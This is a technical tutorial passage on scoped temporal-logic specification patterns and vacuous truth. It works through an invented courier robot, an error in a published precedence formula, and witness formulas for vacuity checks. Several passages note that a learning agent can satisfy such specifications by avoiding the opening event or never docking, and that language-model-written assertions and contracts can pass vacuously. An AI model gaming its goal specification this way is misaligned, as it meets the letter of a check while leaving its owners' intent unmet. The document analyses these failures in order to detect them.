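# Scoped temporal logic patterns when the opening event never occurs

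## Temporal patterns, scopes and vacuous truth

A temporal specification describes the order of events in a run of a system, such as that a lock opens only after a request or that a lift never moves with its doors open. Engineers write these specifications in a formal language so that a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a finite model, can decide whether the system satisfies them. Many requirements apply only to part of a run, called the scope, which begins and ends with particular events, such as a login and a logout. If the opening event never occurs, the requirement has nothing to apply to and counts as satisfied under the standard catalogue of such specifications. Engineers can allow for this convention when they read a verification result, but it matters more when the specification is a learning agent's goal, because the agent may then succeed by avoiding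 the opening event.

### Traces and four operators

A *trace* is the finite or infinite sequence of states or events that one run produces. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, treats each position in a trace as the set of propositions, or simple yes-or-no statements, that are true at that moment.

The examples use an invented courier robot and invented runs. At each step of a run, at most one of four propositions is true: *pickup* (the robot takes a parcel on board), *handover* (it gives the parcel to the recipient), *wet* (it enters a wet corridor) and *dock* (it returns to its charging dock). A dash marks a step at which none of them is true.

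LTL formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with temporal operators, which refer to positions along the trace. A formula is true or false at each position, and it is true of the whole trace when it is true at the first position.

| Operator | True at a position when | A trace that satisfies the example | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
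| G φ, "always" | φ is true there and at every later position | G ¬wet: –, pickup, –, dock | –, pickup, wet, dock |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true there or at some later position | F handover: pickup, –, handover, dock | pickup, –, –, dock |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that | ¬dock U pickup: –, –, pickup, dock | –, –, – |
| φ W ψ, "weak until" | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true from there on | ¬dock W pickup: –, –, – | –, dock, pickup |

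The last two operators differ on the trace of three dashes, where the robot neither docks nor picks anything up. Since it never docks, it can't dock too early. Strong until (U) still fails on this trace because its second argument has to occur. Weak until (W) drops that condition, so it holds. In symbols, φ W ψ is equivalent to G φ ∨ (φ U ψ), and φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ.

Textbook LTL describes infinite traces, but learning episodes end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), a paper on agents that train against temporal formulas, therefore uses a finite-trace version in which G and F range only over the remaining positions. The courier's runs are also finite, so F handover is false on the trace "pickup, –, –", even if the robot was one step from the recipient's door when time ran out.

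An LTL formula can specify a task for a reinforcement learner, a program that improves its behaviour by trial and reward. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite for such learners, defines the goal as a policy that makes the formula true on the largest possible share of its runs.

### Five patterns and five scopes

Requirements that are easy to state in English can need complicated LTL formulas. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, gave the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The LTL formula for this requirement nests five untils inside one another. Their remedy, first proposed in 1998, was a catalogue of recurring requirements with ready-made formulas, so that an engineer could look up the type of requirement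 and fill in the propositions.

Five of the patterns matter most. The formulas below are their versions for a whole run, from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the web page where the Specification Patterns project publishes its translations.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never occurs | G ¬P |
| Universality | P is true throughout | G P |
| Existence | P occurs at least once | F P |
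| Precedence (S precedes P) | P occurs only if S has occurred first | ¬P W S |
| Response (S responds to P) | every P has an S at the same time or later | G(P → F S) |

Precedence and response are easy to confuse. "The robot hands over a parcel only after a pickup" is a precedence property. A robot that picks up a parcel and keeps it forever satisfies this property but violates the response property "every pickup leads to a handover". Neither pattern pairs events one to one, as Dwyer and colleagues point out. A robot that makes two pickups and then a single handover still satisfies the response property, since the handover comes after both pickups. The catalogue also includes bounded existence ("at most twice", as in the lift example) and chains of several events.

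Each pattern comes with a choice of scope, the part of the trace in which it must hold. In the following eight-step run, the robot docks once and then goes out again: –, pickup, –, dock, –, pickup, –, –. With pickup as the opening event Q and dock as the closing event R, the five scopes select these stretches.

| Scope | Steps it covers in the example |
|---|---|
| Global | 1 to 8 |
| Before R | 1 to 3 |
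| After Q | 2 to 8 |
| Between Q and R | 2 to 3 |
| After Q until R | 2 to 3, and 6 to 8 |

Each such stretch is called an *interval*. "Before R" has no opening event because its interval starts with the run. "Before R" and "after Q" use the first occurrence of their event. *Property Specification Scopes*, another page of the project, attributes this choice to experience with real specifications and adds that the last occurrence would have worked as well. "Between" and "after Q until R" can each pick out several intervals. No docking follows the second pickup, so "between" ignores it, while "after Q until R" opens an interval there that lasts to the end of the run.

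An interval includes its first state and excludes its last. If P must be absent between Q and R, a P in the same state as Q violates the requirement, but a P in the same state as R does not. Dwyer and colleagues chose this rule because it was fairly easy to encode and because nearly all the scoped specifications they had collected already followed it; three instead excluded the first state and included the last. The rule applies to state-based specifications. In event-based specifications where two events cannot coincide, the interval is open at both ends.

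The difference between states and events causes trouble in LTL, whose formulas describe only states. In *Events in Property Patterns*, Chechik and Păun could not apply the catalogue directly to a model of a factory production cell, because their requirements were about changes, such as a magnet switching off. When they rewrote "P is absent between Q and R" so that Q and R were changes, the obvious formula was wrong, and so were their next two attempts to fix it. The courier example avoids this problem because *pickup* is true at the step when the robot lifts the parcel.

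### What engineers specified in practice

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether real requirements fit the catalogue. They went through published verification papers, wrote to researchers and mailing lists, and added student projects from two offerings of a graduate course. Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications*, the web page that describes the collection, gives the example that whenever someone presses the button on a landing, the lift must eventually come to that floor and open its doors. This is a response pattern with global scope, by far the most common combination in the collection.

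| Pattern | Global | Before R | After Q | Between Q and R | After Q until R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 241 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Universality | 110 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Absence | 41 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 9 | 85 |
| Existence | 12 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Precedence | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Chains and bounded existence | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| All matches | 438 | 8 | 25 | 29 | 11 | 511 |

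The remaining 44 specifications matched no pattern, which leaves a match rate of 92%. That figure is somewhat generous, because the team extended the catalogue to include variants found during the survey, 49 of them variants of response, and counted faulty specifications as matches when the intended meaning was clear.

Of the 511 examples, 73 had a scope narrower than the whole run. These included 44 of the 85 absences, which require that something not happen, but only 4 of the 245 responses.

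The authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, 165 before the catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. The share with a scope narrower than the whole run rose from 5% in the earlier set to 33% in the later one. These percentages imply that the group wrote roughly three quarters of all the scoped examples. The survey is therefore good evidence that engineers will use scopes once they have the formulas, but weak evidence of how often people outside the group used them in 1998.

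### Vacuous truth

The response formula G(pickup → F handover) is true on the trace "–, wet, –, dock", in which the robot never picks up a parcel. "If P then φ" means the same as "not P, or φ", so it is true whenever P is false. Since *pickup* is false at all four steps, the implication is true at every step, which is what G requires. The robot hands over nothing, and the formula would be true even if it were unable to.

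*Vacuous satisfaction* means that a formula is true of a trace even though the run never tested the formula's requirement. In a response pattern, the proposition P starts the obligation. We call P the *inner trigger* to distinguish it from the event that opens a scope. If the inner trigger never occurs, there is no obligation to violate.

The convention is sensible. If the formula were false whenever P was missing, "every request gets an answer" would be false of a help desk on a day when nobody called. Researchers in model checking worried, however, that a true verdict can hide a mistake. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* gives the example of a requirement that a grant eventually follows every request, which a system satisfies vacuously if it never sends requests. If the designers expected requests, the model or the formula probably contains an error, and a verdict of "satisfied"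 gives them no reason to look for it. Researchers therefore proposed that the checker also produce an interesting witness, a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request. A formula can serve the same purpose. For G(P → F S), the *witness formula* is F P, which is true exactly when at least one obligation arose.

Bacchiani uses a sharper test, which replaces one part of a formula with something impossible and checks whether a successful trace still passes. If it does, that part made no difference to the result. When S can never happen, G(P → F S) reduces to G ¬P, so any trace that satisfies G ¬P satisfies the original formula whether or not S occurs. His worked example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal square without falling into holes, with the added rule that a visit to a square marked *act* must lead to a later visit to one marked *reset*. Two routes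 reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act* altogether, but both have the same return and a perfect satisfaction score.

Conditional clauses like this are common in instructions for learning agents. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) illustrates the use of LTL with a task in which the agent must reach region A and, if it enters region B, must then reach region C while avoiding region D. An agent that reaches A without ever entering B completes the whole task.

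### The courier's two requirements

The robot's owner wants two things from it.

1. After pickup, the robot hands the parcel over.
2. Between pickup and docking, the robot never enters the wet corridor.

The first is an existence pattern (P is *handover*) with the scope "after Q". The second is an absence pattern (P is *wet*) with the scope "between Q and R". Absence with this scope is the most common scoped combination in the survey, with 18 examples.

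The robot meets both requirements on the run "pickup, –, handover, dock". On "pickup, wet, handover, dock" it meets the first but breaks the second. On "pickup, –, dock" it breaks the first but meets the second, since the parcel stays dry but returns to the dock undelivered. On "–, wet, dock" the robot drives through the corridor without a parcel and returns to the dock. Neither requirement has an interval to apply to on this run, and both count as satisfied because every scope in the catalogue is optional.

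## What each scope says when its opening or closing event is missing

Dwyer and colleagues state that a scope is optional: if its delimiters, the events that mark its beginning and end, do not occur in a run, the specification is true of that run. The same sentence appears on *Property Specification Scopes*. The courier's run "–, wet, –, dock" therefore counts as a success. Similarly, a requirement about what happens after a crash shouldn't fail on runs without a crash.

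However, the rule's wording alone does not settle whether a requirement "between Q and R" lapses or stays in force when a run contains Q but not R. The answer differs from scope to scope and can be found in the formulas.

### The formulas

The LTL page of Specification Patterns lists the global versions of absence, existence and response as G ¬P, F P and G(P → F S).

| Scope | Absence of P | Existence of P | S responds to P |
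|---|---|---|---|
| Before R | F R → (¬P U R) | ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R) | F R → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) U R) |
| After Q | G(Q → G ¬P) | G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P) | G(Q → G(P → F S)) |
| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R W (P ∧ ¬R))) | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) U R)) |
| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → ((P → (¬R U (S ∧ ¬R))) W R)) |

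In the formula for absence between Q and R, the outer G repeats the same check at every step. If Q is true and R is false at a step, and R occurs later, then P must stay false from that step until R occurs. In the response formulas, ¬R U (S ∧ ¬R) requires S to occur before R, so a response at the same step as R is too late.

If Q never occurs, all nine formulas in the "after", "between" and "after until" rows are true whatever else the robot does. Each formula is either an implication whose condition requires Q, which is true because the condition is never met, or a formula that offers G ¬Q as an alternative, which is true because Q is always false. The page's formulas for the remaining patterns have the same or equivalent forms.

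If R never occurs, the "before R" formulas are also true. The absence and response formulas are true because they start with "F R →". The existence formula, ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R), has no such guard, but it is true because the weak until accepts runs in which ¬R stays true forever. With a strong until, the formula would require P even in runs that never reach R.

### Three runs of the courier

To see the scopes at work, it helps to have runs on which the robot does everything wrong. In each of the three invented runs below, the robot enters the wet corridor and hands nothing over. The three requirements are these:

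- Absence: the robot never enters the wet corridor.
- Existence: the robot hands over a parcel.
- Response: whenever the robot enters the wet corridor, a handover follows.

Pickup is the opening event Q and dock is the closing event R. The verdicts are the same for all three requirements, so each cell has one entry.

| Scope | No Q: –, wet, –, dock | Q but no R: pickup, wet, –, – | Q and R: pickup, wet, –, dock |
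|---|---|---|---|
| Global | false | false | false |
| Before R | false | true | false |
| After Q | true | false | false |
| Between Q and R | true | true | false |
| After Q until R | true | false | false |

The robot breaks every requirement on every run, so a "true" in this table can only mean that the scope selected no interval. All three scopes with an opening event give "true" when pickup is missing. "Before R" gives "true" when the robot never docks, and pickup doesn't affect its result. An owner who cares only about trips with a parcel therefore can't use "before docking" in place of "after pickup".

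The rows for "after Q" and "after Q until R" are identical here, but the two scopes can give different results on other runs. On the run "pickup, handover, dock, wet", the robot enters the corridor only after returning to the dock. "After pickup" covers that step, so absence is false, while "after pickup until docking" covers only the first two steps, so absence is true.

The "after pickup" and "after pickup until docking" scopes also differ for existence when the robot picks up more than one parcel. On "pickup, handover, pickup, –", the formula for "after pickup" is true because a handover came after the first pickup. The formula for "after pickup until docking" is false because it requires a handover after every pickup. A robot that delivers its first parcel and keeps all later ones therefore meets the "after Q" form of the owner's first requirement.

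### "Between" and "after until"

The "between" and "after pickup until docking" scopes give different results for the run "pickup, wet, –, –", in which the robot never docks. Under "between", there is no interval, so the requirement to keep out of the wet corridor does not apply. Under "after pickup until docking", the interval lasts to the end of the run, so the robot has broken the requirement.

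With "between", the formula is still true after the robot has carried a parcel through the water in the corridor. It becomes false if the robot then docks, even though docking is harmless in itself, so a learning agent can gain by never docking. With "after pickup until docking", the formula becomes false as soon as the robot enters the corridor and stays false whatever the robot does later.

For the existence pattern, the "between" and "after until" formulas differ in a single operator. For example, a robot may be required to hand over a parcel between pickup and docking, but in the run "pickup, –, –, –" it only drives around after pickup. The "between" formula contains ¬dock W (handover ∧ ¬dock), which is true because the robot never docks. The "after until" formula contains ¬dock U (handover ∧ ¬dock), which is false because the robot never hands over the parcel.

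Absence formulas use the strong and weak until the other way round from existence formulas, which makes them easy to get wrong from memory. "Between" uses the strong until with a guard, F R, that switches the requirement off when R is missing. "After until" uses the weak until without the guard, so P has to stay false until R occurs, or forever if R never does. The operators are reversed because doing nothing satisfies an absence but not an existence, and a weak until in an existence formula would let the robot wait forever.

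Salamah and Gates (2005), in *Supporting Documentation for the SPS-Prospec Case Study*, tested these formulas with the model checker Spin. Their test program counted from 0 to 20, and they defined P, Q and R as conditions on the counter so that they could choose when each occurred. In one pair of tests, Q occurred near the start and neither P nor R ever did. Existence "between" Q and R passed, and existence "after Q until R" failed. In another pair, the run contained a complete interval from Q to R with a P in it, then a second Q with no P or R after it. The results were the same.

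The same report contains a table of expected results in which "between" fails when Q occurs alone. The test run and the formula both contradict that entry. The table is almost a line-for-line copy of the one for "after until", so the entry is most likely a copying mistake. Salamah, Gates and colleagues (2005) published the case study as *Verifying Pattern-Generated LTL Formulas*. They reported several errors in the catalogue's formulas and in those of Prospec, another tool that generates LTL from patterns.

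The right scope depends on whether the requirement should apply when the interval never closes. Suppose someone must sign a form between opening it and submitting it. A form that nobody submits needs no signature, so "between" is correct. In the courier's wet corridor, though, water damages the parcel whether or not the robot returns to the dock, so "after pickup until docking" matches the owner's concern better than the more natural wording, "between pickup and docking".

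The choice of scope matters more when episodes are finite. If every run stops after a fixed number of steps, the runs without R include those that ran out of time on the way back to the dock. "Between" counts all of them as successes, even those with a soaked parcel. "After until" checks the absence requirement on the steps that took place, which is reasonable, but it also fails an existence requirement when the robot was one step away from the recipient.

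A similar mistake can affect "before R", which has no "until" variant in the catalogue. fortiss' *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019) is a bug report about a tool that generates formulas from the catalogue. For absence before R, the tool produced F P → (¬P U R) instead of the catalogue's F R → (¬P U R). The faulty formula is equivalent to ¬P W R, so it forbids P for the whole run if R never occurs, whereas the catalogue's formula imposes no restriction in that case.

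The same substitution caused a worse error in the universality pattern. F P → (P U R) is true of any run in which P is never true, but if R first occurs after the first step, such a run violates the requirement "P is true throughout, before R". The developers closed the report about a month after it came in.

### Scopes as sets of intervals

So far the optional-scope rule has been a convention that the formulas follow. Bryndin (2010), in the master's thesis *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, gives definitions that imply the rule. He treats a scope as a set of intervals. Positions in the trace start at 0, and [i, j) contains the positions from i up to but not including j.

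| Scope | Intervals in the set |
|---|---|
| Global | [0, ∞) |
| Before R | [0, j), where j is the first position with R; none if R never occurs or is true at position 0 |
| After Q | [i, ∞), where i is the first position with Q; none if Q never occurs |
| Between Q and R | [i, j) for every position i with Q and without R, where j is the next position with R |
| After Q until R | all the intervals of "between", plus [i, ∞) for every position i with Q from which R never occurs |

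On the run "–, pickup, –, dock, –, pickup, –, –", the set of intervals for "between pickup and docking" is {[1, 3)}. The set for "after pickup until docking" also contains the interval that starts at the second pickup, at position 5. Such an interval ends at ∞ in Bryndin's infinite traces and with the last step in the courier's finite runs.

With S for the set of intervals, the patterns become statements about S:

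- Absence: for every interval I in S and every position n in I, P is false at n.
- Existence: for every interval I in S there is a position n in I at which P is true.
- Response: for every interval I in S and every position n in I at which P is true, there is a position m in I, at n or later, at which the responding event is true.

Each statement begins with "for every interval in S". If S is empty, no interval can be a counterexample, so the statement is true. To get a different result, a specifier has to add the condition that S is not empty, as Bryndin does in a separate pattern he calls Strong Existence.

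The definitions let Bryndin derive formulas and compare them with the published ones. Previous authors had to guess a formula and then test it. He derived formulas by hand for absence, existence and universality under all five scopes, but for precedence and response only under the global scope. By his count, those combinations cover 89% of the 555 surveyed specifications. Most published formulas agreed with his. He found that ¬R is redundant in the absence and universality formulas for "between" and "after until", because ¬P U R is already true whenever R is. The remaining discrepancies all concerned existence, and all but one came from empty intervals.

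The exception involves repeated opening events. The catalogue's diagram of the scopes seems to show an interval running from the earliest Q to the next R, but the formulas start a new interval at every Q. This makes no difference for absence, because the shorter intervals lie inside the longest one, but it can change the result for existence. On the run "pickup, handover, pickup, dock", the interval from the first pickup to docking contains a handover but the interval from the second pickup doesn't, so the formula is false. Bryndin chose the reading that matches the formula. Salamah and Gates had expected the other reading. They placed P between two Qs, with a closing R after the second Q, and predicted that existence would hold, but recorded a violation.

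Precedence has the same problem, although Bryndin mentions only existence. On the trace Q, S, Q, P, R, the requirement that S precede P between Q and R holds if the scope starts at the first Q. If it starts at the second Q, P occurs without an S before it, which makes the published formula, G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U (S ∨ R))), false.

The courier's owner probably prefers the formula's reading, which starts an interval at each pickup and so requires a handover after the last one. Two parcels picked up on one trip should mean two handovers, but the formula doesn't require two, since "pickup, pickup, handover, dock" also passes.

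### Empty intervals

A scope includes its first state but not its last, so it is empty if both are the same state. This happens when R is true in the first state of a run with the scope "before R", or when Q and R are true in the same state with the scope "between" or "after until". The optional-scope rule does not apply in these cases because the delimiters are present.

An interval without states satisfies absence, universality, precedence and response, but not existence, because it can't contain a P. Bryndin found that the published existence formulas treat such intervals differently depending on the scope. If R is true in the first state, existence "before R" is false. If Q and R are true in the same state, the formulas for existence "between Q and R" and "after Q until R" don't check that state, because they apply only where Q ∧ ¬R holds. They are then true unless they fail elsewhere.

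The first situation is quite likely in practice, because a simulated robot often starts each run in its dock. Suppose that *dock* is true whenever the robot is standing there, and that the owner asks for a handover before docking. The formula is ¬dock W (handover ∧ ¬dock). Because *dock* is true at the first step, the formula is false whatever the robot does later. The requirement that the robot stay out of the wet corridor before docking is instead true of every run that starts in the dock, even if the robot enters the corridor afterwards. Both problems disappear if *dock* is true only at the step when the robot arrives, as *pickup* is true only at the step when it lifts the parcel.

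In the second situation, more than one proposition can be true at a time, and the parcels wait at the dock. The robot picks up a parcel while docked, drives through the wet corridor and hands the parcel over. The requirement "never wet after pickup until docking" has the formula G((pickup ∧ ¬dock) → (¬wet W dock)). At the only step where *pickup* is true, *dock* is also true, so the left side of the implication is false at every step and the formula is true. The opening event occurs, but the scope selects no interval. Because F pickup is true on this run, a designer who wants to know whether the robot ever faced the requirement needs to check F(pickup ∧ ¬dock) instead.

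Bryndin saw no good argument against either treatment of empty intervals, so he formalized both. His *strong* scopes never contain an empty interval, while his *weak* scopes contain one whenever the delimiters coincide. The published existence formula for "before R" matches the weak scope, and the formulas for "between" and "after until" match the strong scope.

| Existence of P when … | Strong scope | Weak scope | Published formula |
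|---|---|---|---|
| R is true in the first state ("before R") | true | false | false |
| the only Q coincides with R ("between") | true | false | true |
| the only Q coincides with R ("after until") | true | false | true |
| Q never occurs ("after", "between", "after until") | true | true | true |
| R never occurs ("before R") | true | true | true |

Bryndin's strong scopes do not require the opening event to occur, although the name may suggest this by analogy with strong until, which requires its second argument to become true. If Q never occurs, existence is true under both his strong and his weak scopes, as the table shows. The strong and weak versions of "after Q" are identical because that scope can never be empty once Q has occurred. Where the two versions of a scope differ, existence is harder to satisfy under the weak one, because it can also fail on an empty interval. To require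 the opening event, a formula uses the Strong Existence pattern, which can be combined with either type of scope.

### An error in the precedence formula

For precedence after Q, the LTL page has the formula

G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬P W S)).

The formula is meant to express that, from the first Q onwards, P occurs only if S has occurred first. The trace Q, P, Q violates this requirement, because P follows the first Q and S never occurs. The formula is still true on this trace, because F(Q ∧ …) requires only that *some* Q satisfy the condition in the brackets, and the second Q does, since no P comes after it. The formula can therefore miss a violation if the opening event occurs again later.

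Suppose that once a courier robot has picked up a parcel, it may dock only after handing one over. Q is *pickup*, P is *dock* and S is *handover*. A robot that returns to the dock with a parcel undelivered violates the requirement, but it can make the published formula true again by picking up another parcel.

The error probably comes from the formula for existence, G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P), which has the same shape and is correct. If P occurs after some later Q, it also occurs after the first one, so it doesn't matter which Q the formula uses. This doesn't hold for precedence, because an interval that starts at a later Q may leave out the P that caused the violation.

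The repair is to tie the check to the first Q:

¬Q W (Q ∧ (¬P W S)).

The scope remains optional, since a run without Q satisfies the weak until. If Q does occur, the precedence requirement must now hold from the first Q onward, because the formula requires ¬Q at every step before the scope opens. The table compares the two formulas on invented runs of the courier.

| Run | Published formula | Formula tied to the first Q |
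|---|---|---|
| –, –, dock | true | true |
| pickup, handover, dock | true | true |
| pickup, dock | false | false |
| pickup, dock, pickup | true | false |
| pickup, dock, pickup, handover, dock | true | false |

Bryndin's thesis contains both versions. He quotes the form G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ …) for precedence when discussing repeated delimiters, and concludes that it respects the first occurrence of Q. His appendix of the catalogue's original formulas gives precedence after Q as ¬Q W (Q ∧ (¬P W S)). He attributes both to the same web page and does not comment on the difference. He would have found it if he had tested both versions in his proofs, but he proved precedence only for the global scope.

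Other notations in the same catalogue don't have the error. Specification Patterns also gives formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching futures of a system and puts A in front of a condition that must hold on every branch. The CTL formula is A[¬Q W (Q ∧ A[¬P W S])], which starts from the first Q. Dwyer and colleagues printed the LTL, CTL and regular-expression versions side by side in 1999 as an example of a pattern entry. The regular expression also starts from the first Q. It skips everything that isn't Q, reads one Q, and then allows either no P at all or an S before any P. Of the three, only the LTL formula accepts the sequence Q, P, Q.

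Only one of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey combined precedence with "after Q", so the error probably did little harm in that sample. The LTL page still has the error, and anyone who copies the formula from there should replace it with the one tied to the first Q.

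## Whether adding a scope removes vacuous satisfaction

With the catalogue's formulas, adding a scope to a response requirement lets more runs pass vacuously, because every run that passes the unscoped version vacuously still does so, and other runs join them. A designer who finds that a requirement passes only because its trigger never occurs may still try to fix this by limiting the requirement to part of the run, since "after pickup" sounds more specific than "always" and so harder to satisfy by accident. Showing that scopes have the opposite effect takes an exact test for vacuity.

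### The replacement test

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh published such a test in 1997 in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*. By their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the system would still satisfy it. Trying every replacement is impossible, but it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Their method covered a fragment of a branching-time logic, and Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* extended it to a much larger logic that includes LTL.

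The hardest replacement is *false* if the part stands under an even number of negations and *true* if it stands under an odd number, where the left side of an implication counts as one negation. The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose a part of the formula that occurs only once.
2. Replace it with the harder of the two constants and simplify. Call the result the strengthened formula.
3. Check the strengthened formula. If it is still true, the part made no difference.

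In G(P → F S), the response S is not under a negation, so replacing it with *false* strengthens the formula to G ¬P. Its negation, F P, is the witness formula. The same step gives a witness formula for any other pattern. A counterexample to the strengthened formula is a run on which the response mattered, so a model checker gets an example run without extra computation.

The restriction to parts that occur once is important. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes the test as trying the "most challenging assignments" to a part, and warns that a part with several occurrences may have no single hardest value. The catalogue contains examples. In the formula for absence between Q and R,

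G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)),

R occurs three times. Replacing all three with *true* makes the condition ¬R fail, and replacing them with *false* makes F R fail. Either way the formula becomes true of every run, so neither constant makes it harder to satisfy. P occurs only once, and the test works for it.

The result also depends on which part of the formula one replaces. In absence after Q, G(Q → G ¬P), Q is on the left of an implication, so replacing it with *true* makes the formula hardest to satisfy and gives the global absence G ¬P. A robot that keeps its parcels dry and never enters the corridor at any other time satisfies this stronger formula too. The original formula is then vacuous in Q by Beer and colleagues' definition, even though the robot did everything its owner required and more. To check whether a run tested the requirement, one has to replace what the pattern demands or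 forbids, which is P in an absence and S in a response.

### How often formulas pass vacuously

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. Both observations come from one team's experience rather than a survey, and they concern first runs, when mistakes are most common. They do show that vacuous passes were routine even among specialists with good reason to write correct formulas.

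Hardware tools now routinely check for vacuous satisfaction. In the workflow of *Verify the Verifier* (2026), the commercial tool JasperGold tries to prove assertions, which are conditions that a circuit must always meet. It also checks whether any run can reach each assertion's trigger, which is a practical version of checking the witness formula F P.

Language models have added new ways to write a trigger that never fires. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) warns that a model may invent a signal that the circuit does not contain, in which case the trigger may never become active and the tool proves the assertion within a few cycles. In a subtler example from *LASA* (2025), the signal exists, and the assertion says that a counter above 1 must fall by one at the next clock tick. If the counter is stuck at 0 or 1, the assertion never applies. LASA's filter discards such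 assertions.

Counts of vacuous satisfaction are harder to find than examples, and the largest recent one covers program contracts, not temporal formulas. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote contracts for Rust programs. A contract consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The verifier Verus accepted 7,081 of the evaluated files. In 104 of these, about 1.5%, no input met the precondition or every output met the postcondition.

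The methods behind this average differ widely. Using the same model, GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had 77.0% of its contracts accepted and the StarVerus workflow had 73.4%. But about 13% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that every output meets, compared with less than 1% of StarVerus's. Ranking the two by acceptance alone would put AutoVerus first despite its larger share of such contracts.

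The 1.5% isn't comparable with the 20% from IBM. Wang and colleagues looked for contracts that are logically empty, whatever the program does. Beer and colleagues counted formulas that were empty relative to a particular design, such as a sensible rule about requests in a circuit that never sends any. Scopes produce the second kind, which a purely logical check can't find. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates English requirements into LTL, rejects formulas that are true of every run or of none. The formula G(pickup → G ¬wet) passes this check because some logically possible runs satisfy it and others violate it, even though a robot with no gripper would satisfy it vacuously.

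*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a related check on machine-written mathematics. It replaces the conclusion of a formal theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The check was a response to a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Its assumptions could not all be true, but a translation of the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful, so reading the text alone was not enough to catch the problem.

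### Witness formulas for scoped patterns

In the absence formulas P stands under one negation, so *true* replaces it. The table shows what happens in each scope.

| Scope | Absence formula with P replaced by *true* | Simplified | Witness formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before R | F R → (false U R) | F R → R | ¬R ∧ F R |
| After Q | G(Q → G false) | G ¬Q | F Q |
| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (false U R)) | G ¬(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) | F(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) |
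| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (false W R)) | G ¬(Q ∧ ¬R) | F(Q ∧ ¬R) |

In the "between" and "after until" patterns, false U R and false W R both reduce to R, because an until whose left side is always false holds only if its right side is true at the current step. The implication then requires R to be true at a step where its condition requires R to be false, so it holds only if the condition is never met.

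Each witness formula is true exactly when the scope picks out an interval with at least one step. The ¬R excludes the empty intervals that arise when the opening and closing events coincide. Universality gives the same witness formulas. So does existence, where *false* replaces P, except that the test yields F R alone for existence before R. The formula for existence before R is false if R is true at the first step, so the two witnesses agree on runs that satisfy that formula.

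The response pattern G(Q → G(P → F S)) has a trigger, P, inside the scope that Q opens. Replacing S with *false* gives G(Q → G ¬P), which means that the trigger never occurs from Q onward. The negation of this formula, F(Q ∧ F P), is false if the scope never opens, and also if it opens but the trigger never occurs inside it.

| Scope | Witness for absence, existence and universality | Witness for response |
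|---|---|---|
| Global | true on every run | F P |
| Before R | ¬R ∧ F R | F R ∧ (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R)) |
| After Q | F Q | F(Q ∧ F P) |
| Between Q and R | F(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) | F(Q ∧ F R ∧ (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) |
| After Q until R | F(Q ∧ ¬R) | F(Q ∧ (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) |

As in the response pattern, P is an inner trigger in precedence, because the formula reduces to absence of P if S can never occur. The test must start from the correct formula, however. With the faulty LTL formula for precedence after Q, it produces F Q ∧ G(Q → F P), which is true only if a P follows *every* Q. The corrected formula gives F(Q ∧ F P).

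For a response after Q, the witness formula gives the same verdict on two situations that an owner would judge very differently. One such requirement is that, after pickup, a handover follows whenever the robot enters the wet corridor.

| Invented run | F pickup | F wet | F(pickup ∧ F wet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –, wet, –, dock | false | true | false | the scope never opened |
| pickup, –, handover, dock | true | false | false | the scope opened, but the trigger never occurred |
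| wet, pickup, handover, dock | true | true | false | the trigger occurred only outside the scope |
| pickup, wet, handover, dock | true | true | true | the run tested the requirement |

All four runs satisfy the requirement. In the second run, the robot did its job and kept the parcel dry, so vacuity at the inner trigger is not a problem. In the first run, the robot carried nothing. The combined witness alone doesn't distinguish these two runs, so recording F pickup as well is useful. Separate checks on the two events aren't enough, because in the third run both events occur but in the wrong order.

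### Scoped and unscoped versions compared

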